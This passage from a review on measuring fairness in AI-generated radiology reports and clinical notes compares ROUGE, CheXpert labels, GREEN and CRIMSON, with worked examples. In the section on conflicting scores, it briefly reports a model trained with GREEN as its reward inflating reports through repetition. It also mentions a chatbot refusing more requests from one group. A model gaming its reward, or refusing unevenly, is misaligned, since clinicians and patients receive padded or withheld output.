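(BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in two texts.) ROUGE-L is ahead of CheXbert in every row. In the last row, ignoring ties, ROUGE-L ranked about 84% of pairs in the same order as the radiologists, compared with 59% for CheXbert. With only 50 references, however, the two scores' confidence intervals overlap in the other three rows.

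Reports chosen for a high score are unlike typical model output. Choosing them this way can also lower a metric's correlation, because the chosen reports differ less on that metric. That narrowing doesn't explain CheXbert's low correlations, since its correlation was highest on the reports chosen for their CheXbert score.

The radiologists' counts are themselves noisy. Li and colleagues calculated how well pairs of radiologists agreed on the number of significant errors of each type, and found average correlations between 0.12 and 0.55. They conclude that following these counts is not enough to show that a score is reliable. But averaging six radiologists removes some of the noise. The usual formula for the reliability of an average is:

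> Reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of radiologists and r is the correlation between two of them. With six radiologists, the reliability of their average is 0.80 if r is 0.4, but only 0.45 if r is 0.12. The averages are therefore a reasonable standard for some types of error and a poor one for others.

Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 difficult cases, called RadJudge, for which three chest radiologists agreed on how to rank the generated reports. CheXbert ranked the reports correctly in 8 cases, ROUGE-L in 2, GREEN in 10 and CRIMSON in all 30. CRIMSON's result is weak evidence because the same team designed both the metric and the cases. The comparison between CheXbert and ROUGE-L does not have this problem, but it is small. They never both ranked the same case correctly, and if they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about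 11% of the time.

ROUGE can do better on ReXVal and worse on RadJudge because the two tests contain different kinds of error. Suppose the reference is "Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly."

| Generated report | Significant errors | ROUGE-1 | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
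| Large right pleural effusion. Severe cardiomegaly. | 3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Slight effusion on the left. The heart is mildly enlarged. | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the first three reports, each error changes a word, so ROUGE falls as the errors add up. CheXpert F1 stays at 1 because the labels don't record side or severity. The fourth report is correct but uses different words, so it gets the lowest ROUGE score.

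A test of reports like the first three would favour ROUGE. ReXVal is probably similar, since reports with more errors tend to differ in more words. ReXVal also uses the same six error types as GREEN, and the CheXpert labels can reflect only two of them, false findings and missing findings. RadJudge includes more cases in which similar wording means different things or different wording means the same thing. CheXbert passed two of RadJudge's three cases on paraphrasing, and ROUGE-L passed none. Neither passed any of the cases on wrong locations.

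### Harmless rewording and hospital style

Li and colleagues tested the difference between rewording and error directly. They had a language model make one change to each report, and clinicians checked the results. In 200 pairs the change was a serious error, such as "right" for "left". In another 200 it was harmless, such as "opacity behind the heart" for "retrocardiac opacity". A good score should be low for the serious errors and high for the harmless changes. The averages, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

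| Score | Serious errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

ROUGE-L was much higher for the reports with serious errors, when it should have been lower. CheXbert F1 was in the right order, but the difference was less than three points and the confidence intervals overlap. CheXbert F1 was lower than ROUGE-L (69.2 compared with 88.7) when the change reversed a statement that something was absent, but it stayed at 99.9 when the model moved a finding to the wrong place.

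The way the team built the pairs exaggerates ROUGE's failure. They kept most of the surrounding text for serious errors but often cut it for harmless changes, so that a score could not be high just because the reports were similar overall. A changed word makes up a larger share of a shorter text, so it lowers ROUGE more. With equal amounts of text, the 22-point difference would probably shrink.

In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same 400 pairs to test whether scores could separate serious errors from harmless changes. For each score, they chose the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of mistake. CheXbert correctly identified 47% of the serious errors and 49% of the harmless changes, which is about chance. GREEN identified 53.5% and 41.5%, and CRIMSON 75% and 80.5%. BLEU identified only 19% of each, far below chance, because it was usually lower for the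 harmless pairs than for the serious ones, partly due to their length.

Hospital style is another source of harmless variation. Banerjee and colleagues showed that most scores rise when the reference is written in the same style as the generated report. Relative to the variation between reports, the effect on BLEU-2 was about four times as large as the effect on CheXbert similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two reports instead of their labels.

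An internist and a radiology resident also counted the errors in the 240 flawed reports. BLEU-2 tended to be higher for reports with more errors at all six hospitals, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.20 (positive values mean that reports with fewer errors scored higher). This may be partly an artefact, since GPT-4 could insert more errors into a long report and still leave most of it unchanged. The correlation for CheXbert similarity ranged from −0.06 in Lebanon to 0.45 in Taiwan. With 40 reports per hospital, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.4 between the highest and lowest of six hospitals, so the study does not establish that CheXbert works better in some countries than in others.

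In these tests, rewording and changes of style affect CheXpert labels less than they affect ROUGE. The labels also detect some cases where a report wrongly denies a finding with barely any change in wording, but ROUGE picks up many errors of side, severity and size that the labels leave out. Neither score tracks radiologists' judgment closely enough to be trusted over the other whenever they disagree.

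### What equal measurement means

Even a score that works well on average could be unsuitable for comparing groups. A score measures two groups equally if reports of the same clinical quality get the same average score in both:

> Average score in group A for quality q = average score in group B for quality q, for every level of quality q

A score can correlate highly with radiologists' ratings overall and still be less accurate for some groups. Suppose a score matches the ratings exactly, except that it is 0.05 too low for patients over 80. Across all patients, the correlation would still be close to 1. But if both age groups received equally good reports, the score would show a gap of 0.05 between them. To detect this error, researchers have to compare the score with radiologists' ratings separately in each group. Neither the CLARITY study nor the tests of CRIMSON did so.

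An overall score can also stay almost constant while reports change for one group. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, a model trained on balanced data and models trained on data skewed towards one sex all had BERTScores between 0.76 and 0.78. But Weighted Association Erasure, which measures lost sex-related vocabulary, was −0.05 for the balanced model, +0.79 with one skew and −0.94 with the other.

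ROUGE and the CheXpert labeler take only text as input, so neither can treat a sentence differently because of the patient's age or race. They measure groups unequally when the groups' reports contain different sentences. ROUGE very likely does this, because correct reports on normal X-rays share more stock phrases than correct reports on complicated ones.

### Labeler errors in older patients

The best evidence on whether CheXpert measures every group equally well comes from *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (Santomartino and colleagues, 2024). The study compared the output of the CheXpert labeler and three others with radiologists' labels for 14 conditions in the same reports. It used 692 MIMIC reports, chosen to balance age, sex, race and ethnicity, and 3,665 reports from Indiana University. The CheXpert labeler got 90.2% of the labels right in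 the MIMIC reports and 92.6% in the Indiana reports.

CheXpert, RadReportAnnotator (a neural labeler) and cTAKES (a hybrid of rules and machine learning) all had their highest error rates for patients over 80. The mean across the three was 15.8%, so CheXpert's own rate could be higher or lower. GPT-4, the fourth labeler, had its highest error rate, 8.3%, for patients aged 60 to 80.

The labeler makes more errors on older patients' reports, probably because older patients have more findings. It can easily label a condition correctly when the report never mentions it, but each mention is a phrase it could misread. If so, the labeler could be equally accurate for older and younger patients whose reports have the same content, yet still make more errors on average for older patients. That difference is enough to affect a comparison by age.

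*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from a system built on CheXbert with two radiologists' labels for a sample of reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the system's agreement with each radiologist was at least 0.910, and the radiologists' agreement with each other was 0.952. Misreading the report text may therefore no longer be the main weakness of label-based scores, at least with CheXbert. However, these overall figures could hide more errors for older patients.

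Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?*, ran six labeling tools on 95,008 reports from a children's hospital. CheXpert and CheXbert each matched the majority vote of the six tools only 56% of the time. For instance, both marked pneumothorax as uncertain in a report that said "No appreciable pneumothorax on the left". But the majority can be wrong, so some labels that differed from it may have been correct. The study also included no adults, so it cannot show that the labelers work worse for children than for adults.

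Another test is to replace the labels and see whether the gaps between groups change. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2025) compares image classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR with CheXpert labels to classifiers trained with labels that a language model extracted from the same reports. With the language model's labels, gaps in false positive rates shrank by 35% to 46% between the youngest and oldest patients, and by 18% to 24% between Black and White patients.

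This suggests that the CheXpert labels caused part of the measured gaps, especially by age, although most of each gap remained with the new labels. How much the CheXpert labels contributed is uncertain because the new labels may have changed what the classifiers learned as well as how the researchers scored them, and a smaller gap is not necessarily a more accurate one. For generated reports, researchers could run this test without retraining the model by scoring the same reports with both sets of labels and comparing the gaps.

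### How labeler errors can raise or lower a score

If a labeler makes more errors for older patients, the effect on their scores depends on whether it makes the same error in both the generated and the reference text. In a related breast imaging study, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), simulated label errors in one group changed how well a classifier appeared to work for that group.

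Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a fracture. The model reports 10 of the fractures, misses the other 10 and raises no false alarms. The labeler labels most sentences correctly but marks a fracture as present whenever a report says "no pneumothorax or bony fracture", an error similar to one that Smit and colleagues found. The table shows what happens if this phrase appears in the reports of 20 patients without a fracture.

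| Where the phrase appears | Correct findings | Missed findings | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither text | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| In both texts | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Only in the reference | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Only in the generated report | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.40 |

The model's reports are equally accurate in all four rows. The labeler mistakenly labels the phrase as a fracture 20 times, and these errors count as 20 successes when the phrase is in both texts but as 20 mistakes when it is in only one.

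In the study by Chen and colleagues, CheXpert scores were mostly higher for older patients. If the labeler's extra errors for these patients mostly affected one text at a time, their true advantage would be larger than the scores suggest. If the errors mostly affected both texts, the advantage could be smaller, or younger patients could even be ahead. Errors in both texts are plausible because a model trained on radiologists' reports learns many of their phrases. Researchers could find out which kind of error dominates by having radiologists label a sample of reference and generated reports from each age group. Checking only the references, as most tests of labelers do, would give the error rate but not the direction of the bias.

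### Errors in the reference reports

Even with a perfect labeler, the CheXpert score would still compare the generated report with a reference that may be wrong. In the CLARITY study, the radiologists also judged the original reports against the images and found 30 of 97 (30.9%) inadmissible. With a sample this size, the true rate for similar examinations could be from about 22% to 40%.

A report was inadmissible if even one relevant category was wrong or missing, so that rate does not mean that almost a third of the patients were misdiagnosed. The radiologists also judged only the findings section, and the original doctor may have mentioned some of the missing points in the impression. The radiologists could also have been wrong. Still, the rate is high enough to matter for any score that treats these reports as correct.

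If reference errors were equally common in every group, they would make the scores less accurate but might not create a gap between groups. Some evidence suggests that their frequency varies by age. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) reports how accurately three human experts identified 26 conditions on chest X-rays without AI help. Their accuracy differed by 11.8 to 14.4 percentage points across age groups and was lower in the older ones. It differed by only 2.7 to 2.9 points across Asian, Black and White patients. These experts did not write the MIMIC-CXR reports, but if the radiologists who did found the same patients difficult, the references for older patients would contain more errors.

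As in the earlier example of underdiagnosis, such errors would lower the score of a model that reads the X-rays correctly and raise the score of one that misses what the radiologists missed. They affect every score that uses a reference report, including GREEN and CRIMSON. To compare groups without these errors, a study needs radiologists to look at the images, as in the CLARITY study, but with enough patients in each group.

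### Weights that depend on age

All the scores discussed so far apply the same rules to every patient. CRIMSON takes the patient's age and the reason for the X-ray into account. Its language model gives each abnormal finding a weight:

| Kind of finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the heart and lungs) |
| Needs action, but not urgently | 0.5 | Moderate pleural effusion |
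| Needs no action | 0.25 | Correctly placed tube |
| Expected or harmless | 0 | Wear in an older patient's spine |

If the generated report gets at least as much right as wrong, and all the details of its findings are correct, the score is:

> CRIMSON = (weight of correct findings − weight of false findings) ÷ weight of all findings in the reference

For example, the same two texts can get different scores for patients of different ages. Suppose a reference describes a moderate pleural effusion, with a weight of 0.5, and calcium deposits in the aorta, and the generated report mentions only the effusion. In a 75-year-old, the deposits are expected, so their weight is 0 and the score is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. In a 25-year-old, they are unusual and may need follow-up, so their weight could be 0.5 and the score would be 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5.

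The argument for such weights is that the same words can differ in clinical quality depending on the patient. The omission could delay a diagnosis in the younger patient but would change little for the older one. Radiologists also vary in whether they mention expected changes in older patients. A score that penalised every such omission would measure the groups unequally, because it would lower older patients' averages for a difference in style.

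The argument against these weights is that they build a judgment about whose findings matter into the score that is supposed to detect unfairness. CRIMSON would not penalize a model that never mentioned aortic calcification in older patients, so comparing CRIMSON scores could not reveal the pattern. That is reasonable only if the omission is harmless, and a finding that is common at 75 can still be a sign of disease. The weights are also uncertain. For errors that both identified, the language model and a radiologist chose the same level of importance 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the radiologist. Baharoon and colleagues do not report whether agreement was lower for older patients.

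CRIMSON scores also depend on case mix. A normal report scores 1 if the reference is normal and 0 if the reference contains any finding with a weight above zero. If the No Finding label identifies normal references fairly well, a model that gave every patient in MIMIC-CXR the same normal report would average about 0.44 for Black patients and 0.35 for White patients.

Researchers who use CRIMSON to compare age groups can check how much its weights matter by rescoring the same reports with the same age entered for every patient. If the gap between groups disappears, it came from the weights, and whether it is unfair depends on whether those weights are right.

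## Choosing fairness metrics for generated medical text

When two scores rank patient groups in opposite order, researchers can rely on one clinical score, report the gap between groups on every score, combine the scores into one number, or ask clinicians to judge a sample of the texts. Each approach has supporters, most of whom were trying to measure text quality rather than compare patient groups.

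### Four ways to handle conflicting scores

Corbière and colleagues argue for a clinical score because overlap scores give a reworded harmless detail as much weight as a missed pneumothorax. Their method, RadMatch, records which finding each error concerns, so anyone can check why a report lost credit. Radiologists who audited it on 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. But 60 studies are too few to show that it works equally well for every patient group. Developers may also train their models to do well on whichever score is used to judge them. According to Corbière and colleagues, training with GREEN as the reward made reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

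Chen and colleagues prefer a separate gap for each score, because a model can be unfair in its style or in its content. Relying on one score can hide a large gap. For LLaVA-Rad, Bhosale and colleagues found a large age gap on GREEN but a much smaller one on BLEU. In *Position*, a paper on fairness in generative models, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) add that a single number can hide a harm that has moved elsewhere, for example if a chatbot produces fewer stereotypes about a group but refuses more requests from that group.

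Reporting separate gaps lets a developer highlight whichever one looks best. Vladimirova and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "Fairness Card" listing their prompts, decoding settings, number of outputs, scores and uncertainty. The card makes selective reporting easier to notice, but someone still has to decide which gap matters.

A combined score produces a decision, but opposite gaps can cancel out when scores are averaged, as they could in RadCliQ. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), a study of generated visit notes, averages seven scores to reduce the influence of any one of them. None of the seven extracts clinical findings, so their average could also miss a gap in clinical content entirely. The equity-scaled score that Bhosale and colleagues use is meant to keep a uniformly poor model from looking fair, but its rankings depend on the units.

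Clinicians can notice harms that are not on any predefined list. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025) favours human evaluation because ROUGE and BLEU scores were very low even between hospital notes and doctors' own discharge summaries. But clinicians have little time. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* describes human review as the most relevant measure but infeasible, and uses a version of ROUGE instead. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, clinicians assessed drafts for sociodemographic bias, but the final test had only nine ratings each for accuracy and completeness, far too few to compare patient groups.

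The result also depends on how strict the clinicians are. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes drafted from recorded consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure, depending on the standard applied.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a compromise in which clinicians list the key facts a summary should contain and several language models vote on whether each fact is there. The models' votes agreed with a panel of seven physicians more closely than a single expert did (kappa of 0.81 versus 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). To use this method for fairness, researchers would still have to measure the agreement separately for each group.

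### Choosing between two models at one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants software that drafts chest X-ray reports and has to choose between Model X and Model Y. It should start with the harm it most wants to prevent, because different harms need different measures:

| Harm | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Drafts omit a finding on the CheXpert list | Sensitivity for that finding |
| Drafts report a finding that is not there | False positive rate for that finding |
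| Drafts give the wrong side or severity | Error counts from GREEN or RadMatch |
| Most patients get the same normal text | Share of unique reports, with CAD for lost vocabulary |
| Drafts for one group take longer to correct | Editing time, or overlap between the draft and the signed report |

ROUGE is reasonable for the last row, since a radiologist who changes many words has more typing to do. This hospital is most worried about missed pleural effusions, so it chooses sensitivity. It also tracks false alarms, because a model can raise its sensitivity by mentioning effusions more often.

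Next, the hospital should settle on the prompt and decoding settings it will use in practice. *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (2025) found that decoding strategy can affect results as much as the choice of model. The decoding strategy can also create a gap between groups. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, radiologists mentioned pneumothorax about equally often for both sexes, but a model sampling at a low temperature strongly associated it with men.

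Fairness results also depend on the prompt. Vladimirova and colleagues tested one language model on four groups defined by sex and religion. Its rate of stereotyped words was above a 5% limit for every group when it continued a story, but below the limit for every group when it wrote a personnel memo.

The hospital then runs both models on one X-ray from each of 3,000 patients under 65 and 3,000 patients aged 65 or over. An effusion is present in 600 of the younger patients and 1,200 of the older ones. The (invented) results are:

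| | Model X, younger | Model X, older | Model Y, younger | Model Y, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusions reported | 420 of 600 (70%) | 960 of 1,200 (80%) | 456 of 600 (76%) | 960 of 1,200 (80%) |
| False alarms | 96 of 2,400 (4%) | 108 of 1,800 (6%) | 168 of 2,400 (7%) | 126 of 1,800 (7%) |
| F1 | 0.753 | 0.847 | 0.745 | 0.840 |

The models look almost the same on F1. Both have an age gap of about 0.09, and Model X scores slightly higher in each group. But Model X misses 30% of the younger patients' effusions, while Model Y misses 24%.

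Part of the age gap could come from case mix, so the hospital compares effusions of similar size. Small effusions are easier to miss, and they make up 60% of effusions in younger patients but 40% in older patients. Model X reports 60% of small effusions in younger patients and 68% in older patients. For large effusions, it reports 85% in younger patients and 88% in older patients. Model Y reports 68% of small effusions and 88% of large ones in both age groups.

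The hospital can now calculate signed gaps with 95% confidence intervals. The middle row shows what the gap would be if the younger patients had the older patients' mix of small and large effusions.

| Older minus younger, in percentage points | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all effusions | +10 (6 to 14) | +4 (0 to 8) |
| Sensitivity, same mix of sizes | +5 (1 to 9) | 0 (−4 to 4) |
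| False positive rate | +2 (1 to 3) | 0 (−2 to 2) |

About half of Model X's gap remains after this adjustment. Its sensitivity and false positive rate are both higher for older patients, which suggests that it mentions effusions more readily in that group. Model Y's overall gap comes from the larger share of small effusions among younger patients, although the interval is also consistent with unequal treatment of up to 4 points in either direction.

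Model Y also finds 36 more effusions, all in younger patients, but it raises 90 more false alarms, or 2.5 for each additional effusion. This is probably a good trade for a hospital that mainly fears missed effusions, because a radiologist who checks the draft can delete a false statement but may not notice an omission. A hospital where false alarms often lead to unnecessary scans could reasonably choose Model X.

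Before it decides, the hospital should have radiologists check a sample of drafts from each age group against the X-rays, without knowing which model wrote each draft. The labeler may be less accurate for one group. Suppose it misses 5% of the correctly reported effusions in older patients' drafts and none in younger patients' drafts. The older patients' true sensitivity would then be about 84% instead of 80%, and both models' age gaps would be larger than measured.

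### What to conclude when scores agree or disagree

Many evaluations report only average ROUGE and CheXpert F1 for each group. There are four possible patterns:

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Same group ahead on both | That group gets better drafts or has easier X-rays | The gap among similar cases |
| Different groups ahead | The averages do not show which group is worse off | The share of normal X-rays, then the measure that fits the harm |
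| Clear gap on one score only | Wording and listed findings differ in different ways, or one score is too noisy | The confidence interval of the other score |
| No clear gap on either | Any gap is small, or the test set is | Interval widths, missed findings, false alarms and overall quality |

For both models, the hospital in the example would probably see ROUGE and F1 rank the age groups in opposite orders. Younger patients have more normal X-rays, which tends to raise ROUGE, while F1 is higher for older patients. The hospital could not use this reversal to choose between the models, because it would look much the same in both.

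If only ROUGE shows a clear gap between patient groups, the radiologists' reports for one group may be written in a different style. But the model could also be getting the side or severity of findings wrong more often for that group, and CheXpert labels don't record either. A gap on CheXpert alone can come from a few words that change the labels but hardly affect ROUGE, such as "no" before "effusion".

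When neither score shows a gap, the confidence interval matters more than the p-value. For example, the test set in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* was too small to rule out a large race gap. Narrow intervals around zero would be much better evidence of equal quality, but the drafts could still be equally poor for everyone.

### How many reports a two-point gap requires

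Researchers can estimate in advance how many reports they need to detect a given gap. For two groups of equal size, with one report per patient:

> Reports per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)² ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The standard deviation describes how much scores vary between individual reports. For a gap of two points (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), the formula gives:

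| Score | Standard deviation | Reports per group |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, discharge summaries | 0.04 | 63 |
| ROUGE-L, chest X-ray reports | 0.10 | 390 |
| Shared facts, discharge summaries | 0.12 | 570 |
| GREEN, chest X-ray reports | 0.30 | 3,500 |
| CheXpert F1, chest X-ray reports | 0.35 | 4,800 |

The first standard deviation is from *Automated generation of discharge summaries*. The third is calculated from a confidence interval in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026). The values for X-ray reports are assumptions carried over from earlier sections.

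Under these assumptions, detecting a two-point gap in CheXpert F1 takes about 12 times as many reports as detecting the same gap in ROUGE-L. A medium-sized test set could therefore show a significant gap on ROUGE-L but not on CheXpert F1, even if both true gaps were two points. Establishing a reversal is harder still because both gaps must be significant. If each has an 80% chance of being significant and the chance errors are independent, both will be significant only 64% of the time.

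Detecting a gap between groups takes more reports in total when the groups are unequal in size. With 3.3 White patients for every Black patient, as in Chen and colleagues' records, detecting a two-point gap in F1 would take about 3,100 Black and 10,400 White patients, about ten times the size of their test set.

Detecting a gap in sensitivity takes even larger samples, because sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the finding. Distinguishing 80% from 78% takes about 6,500 such patients per group, or about 32,500 reports per group if one patient in five has the finding. Distinguishing 80% from 70% takes only about 1,450 reports per group. Hospitals should therefore decide beforehand how small a gap would change their choice.

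Clinicians cannot realistically judge enough drafts to find a small gap between patient groups. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually large evaluation, in which 113 participants made 2,840 judgments on 117 cases. The participants accepted 65.4% of one AI model's drafts and 79.6% of the radiologists' reports. At the AI model's acceptance rate, detecting a two-point gap would take about 9,000 drafts per group, and a ten-point gap about 370. For small gaps, clinicians' time is better used to check whether an automatic score works equally well in each group.

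### Visit notes and discharge summaries

The CheXpert labeler covers only 14 chest observations, so it can't assess a note about diabetes or a sprained ankle. For visit notes, one substitute is MEDCON, which extracts medical concepts such as diseases and drugs from the generated and reference notes and calculates F1 on them. MEDCON covers far more of medicine, but it compares concepts rather than whole statements, so "chest pain" and "no chest pain" can count as a match.

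Other scores compare facts. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a paper on Thai visit notes, uses two such scores alongside ROUGE-L. The first measures how many facts from the physician's note appear in the generated note, with a separate result for clinically important facts. The second checks whether the visit transcript supports each statement in the generated note. Together, the scores separate omissions from unsupported statements, as sensitivity and the false positive rate do for X-ray reports.

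Comparing a generated note with the transcript doesn't reveal errors in the transcript itself. *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI scribes in nursing, cites an evaluation of home care visits in which all four speech-recognition systems performed worse for Black patients than for White patients. If the software transcribes a patient's "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", a note with the wrong dose still agrees with the transcript. To detect this kind of unfairness, researchers need the recording or a transcript that a person has checked.

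Discharge summaries have a different problem, because doctors include information missing from the earlier notes, such as plans for follow-up care. Dua and colleagues split physicians' summaries of 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 facts and found support for only 18.8% of them in the notes given to the models. A perfect summary of those notes would therefore miss most of the facts in the physicians' summaries used as references.

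The FairSumEval method measures overlap separately for facts that are supported by the notes and facts that are not. For summaries by Llama 3.3, the average overlap was 0.255 for supported facts and 0.030 for unsupported facts. ROUGE-L followed the overlap on unsupported facts more closely than the overlap on supported ones, so it is a poor measure of how well a model summarises what it was given.

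This could easily produce a gap between patient groups, although the study did not compare any. Llama's summaries contained 33% of the supported reference facts and 2% of the unsupported ones. Suppose these rates are the same for everyone, but 30% of the reference facts are supported in one group and only 15% in another, perhaps because its patients need more complicated plans for care at home. The model would then include 11% of all reference facts for the first group and 7% for the second, even though it summarised both groups' notes equally well.

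Different metrics can also rank models differently. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, one system led on ROUGE, while a fine-tuned competitor did better on some scores that compare the summary with the source notes. An automated check also flagged 6.35% of 4,538 physician-written reference summaries for possible errors in the number of days since surgery.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared patient-group gaps in ROUGE with gaps in MEDCON or a similar clinical score. The closest evidence comes from *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), which tested a method for writing fictional patient cases. Compared with simple prompting, the method shrank the demographic gaps in perceived quality but widened a gap in how fully the cases covered the required content. So gaps in different measures can move in opposite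 directions outside radiology, but it is still unknown whether ROUGE and a clinical score rank patient groups in opposite orders there.

### Care plans and patient information

Some medical texts have no single correct version to use as a reference. Two nurses could write quite different care plans for the same patient, and both could be good. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (2025) examined GPT-4's care plans without reference texts. Every prompt described a heart patient who becomes upset after a nurse fails to insert an intravenous line, and only the patient's sex, age, income, education and place of residence varied. GPT-4 generated 100 plans for each of 96 patient profiles, 9,600 in all.

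Two researchers recorded which of eight themes each plan contained, and two experienced nurses rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5 for safety, applicability and completeness. The two methods gave conflicting results for income. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Yet the nurses rated plans for low-income patients 0.33 points higher for completeness than plans for middle-income patients, which scored about the same as those for high-income patients. The researchers suggest that the plans for low-income patients were shorter and more focused and that the nurses may have preferred this, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

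The nurses' ratings of completeness and safety also conflicted. Plans for urban patients scored 0.22 points higher than plans for rural patients on completeness, but 0.09 points lower on safety. The safety difference is weak evidence (p = 0.048), because the team estimated 24 such differences and about one would be significant by chance. With 260 urban and 240 rural plans, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.12 points or more. Plans for men scored 0.34 points higher on safety than plans for women, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

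Case mix cannot explain these gaps because every plan addressed the same clinical situation. But different plans are not necessarily unfair. Plans for patients aged 65 or over were 62% more likely than those for young adults to mention family support, which might be sensible or might rest on a stereotype. The pattern could also differ for other illnesses, which the study did not test.

Researchers can measure whether people are likely to understand generated patient information. *Dr. Bias* (2025) compared AI-generated medical advice for different ethnic groups. Advice for Black, Native American and Pacific Islander patients was longer and harder to read than advice for White and Asian patients. Readability formulas use features such as sentence and word length, so they can't detect a wrong dose. Easier advice could also be worse if it left out something important.

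*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) introduces FiSCo, a method that compares responses claim by claim without a reference text. It tests whether responses for different groups differ more than responses for the same group do. The same-group comparison matters because a model rarely writes the same text twice. Applied to the nursing study, FiSCo could test whether plans for low- and high-income patients differ more than the 100 plans for each profile differ from one another. It would show whether income changed the advice, but nurses would still have to judge which advice was better.
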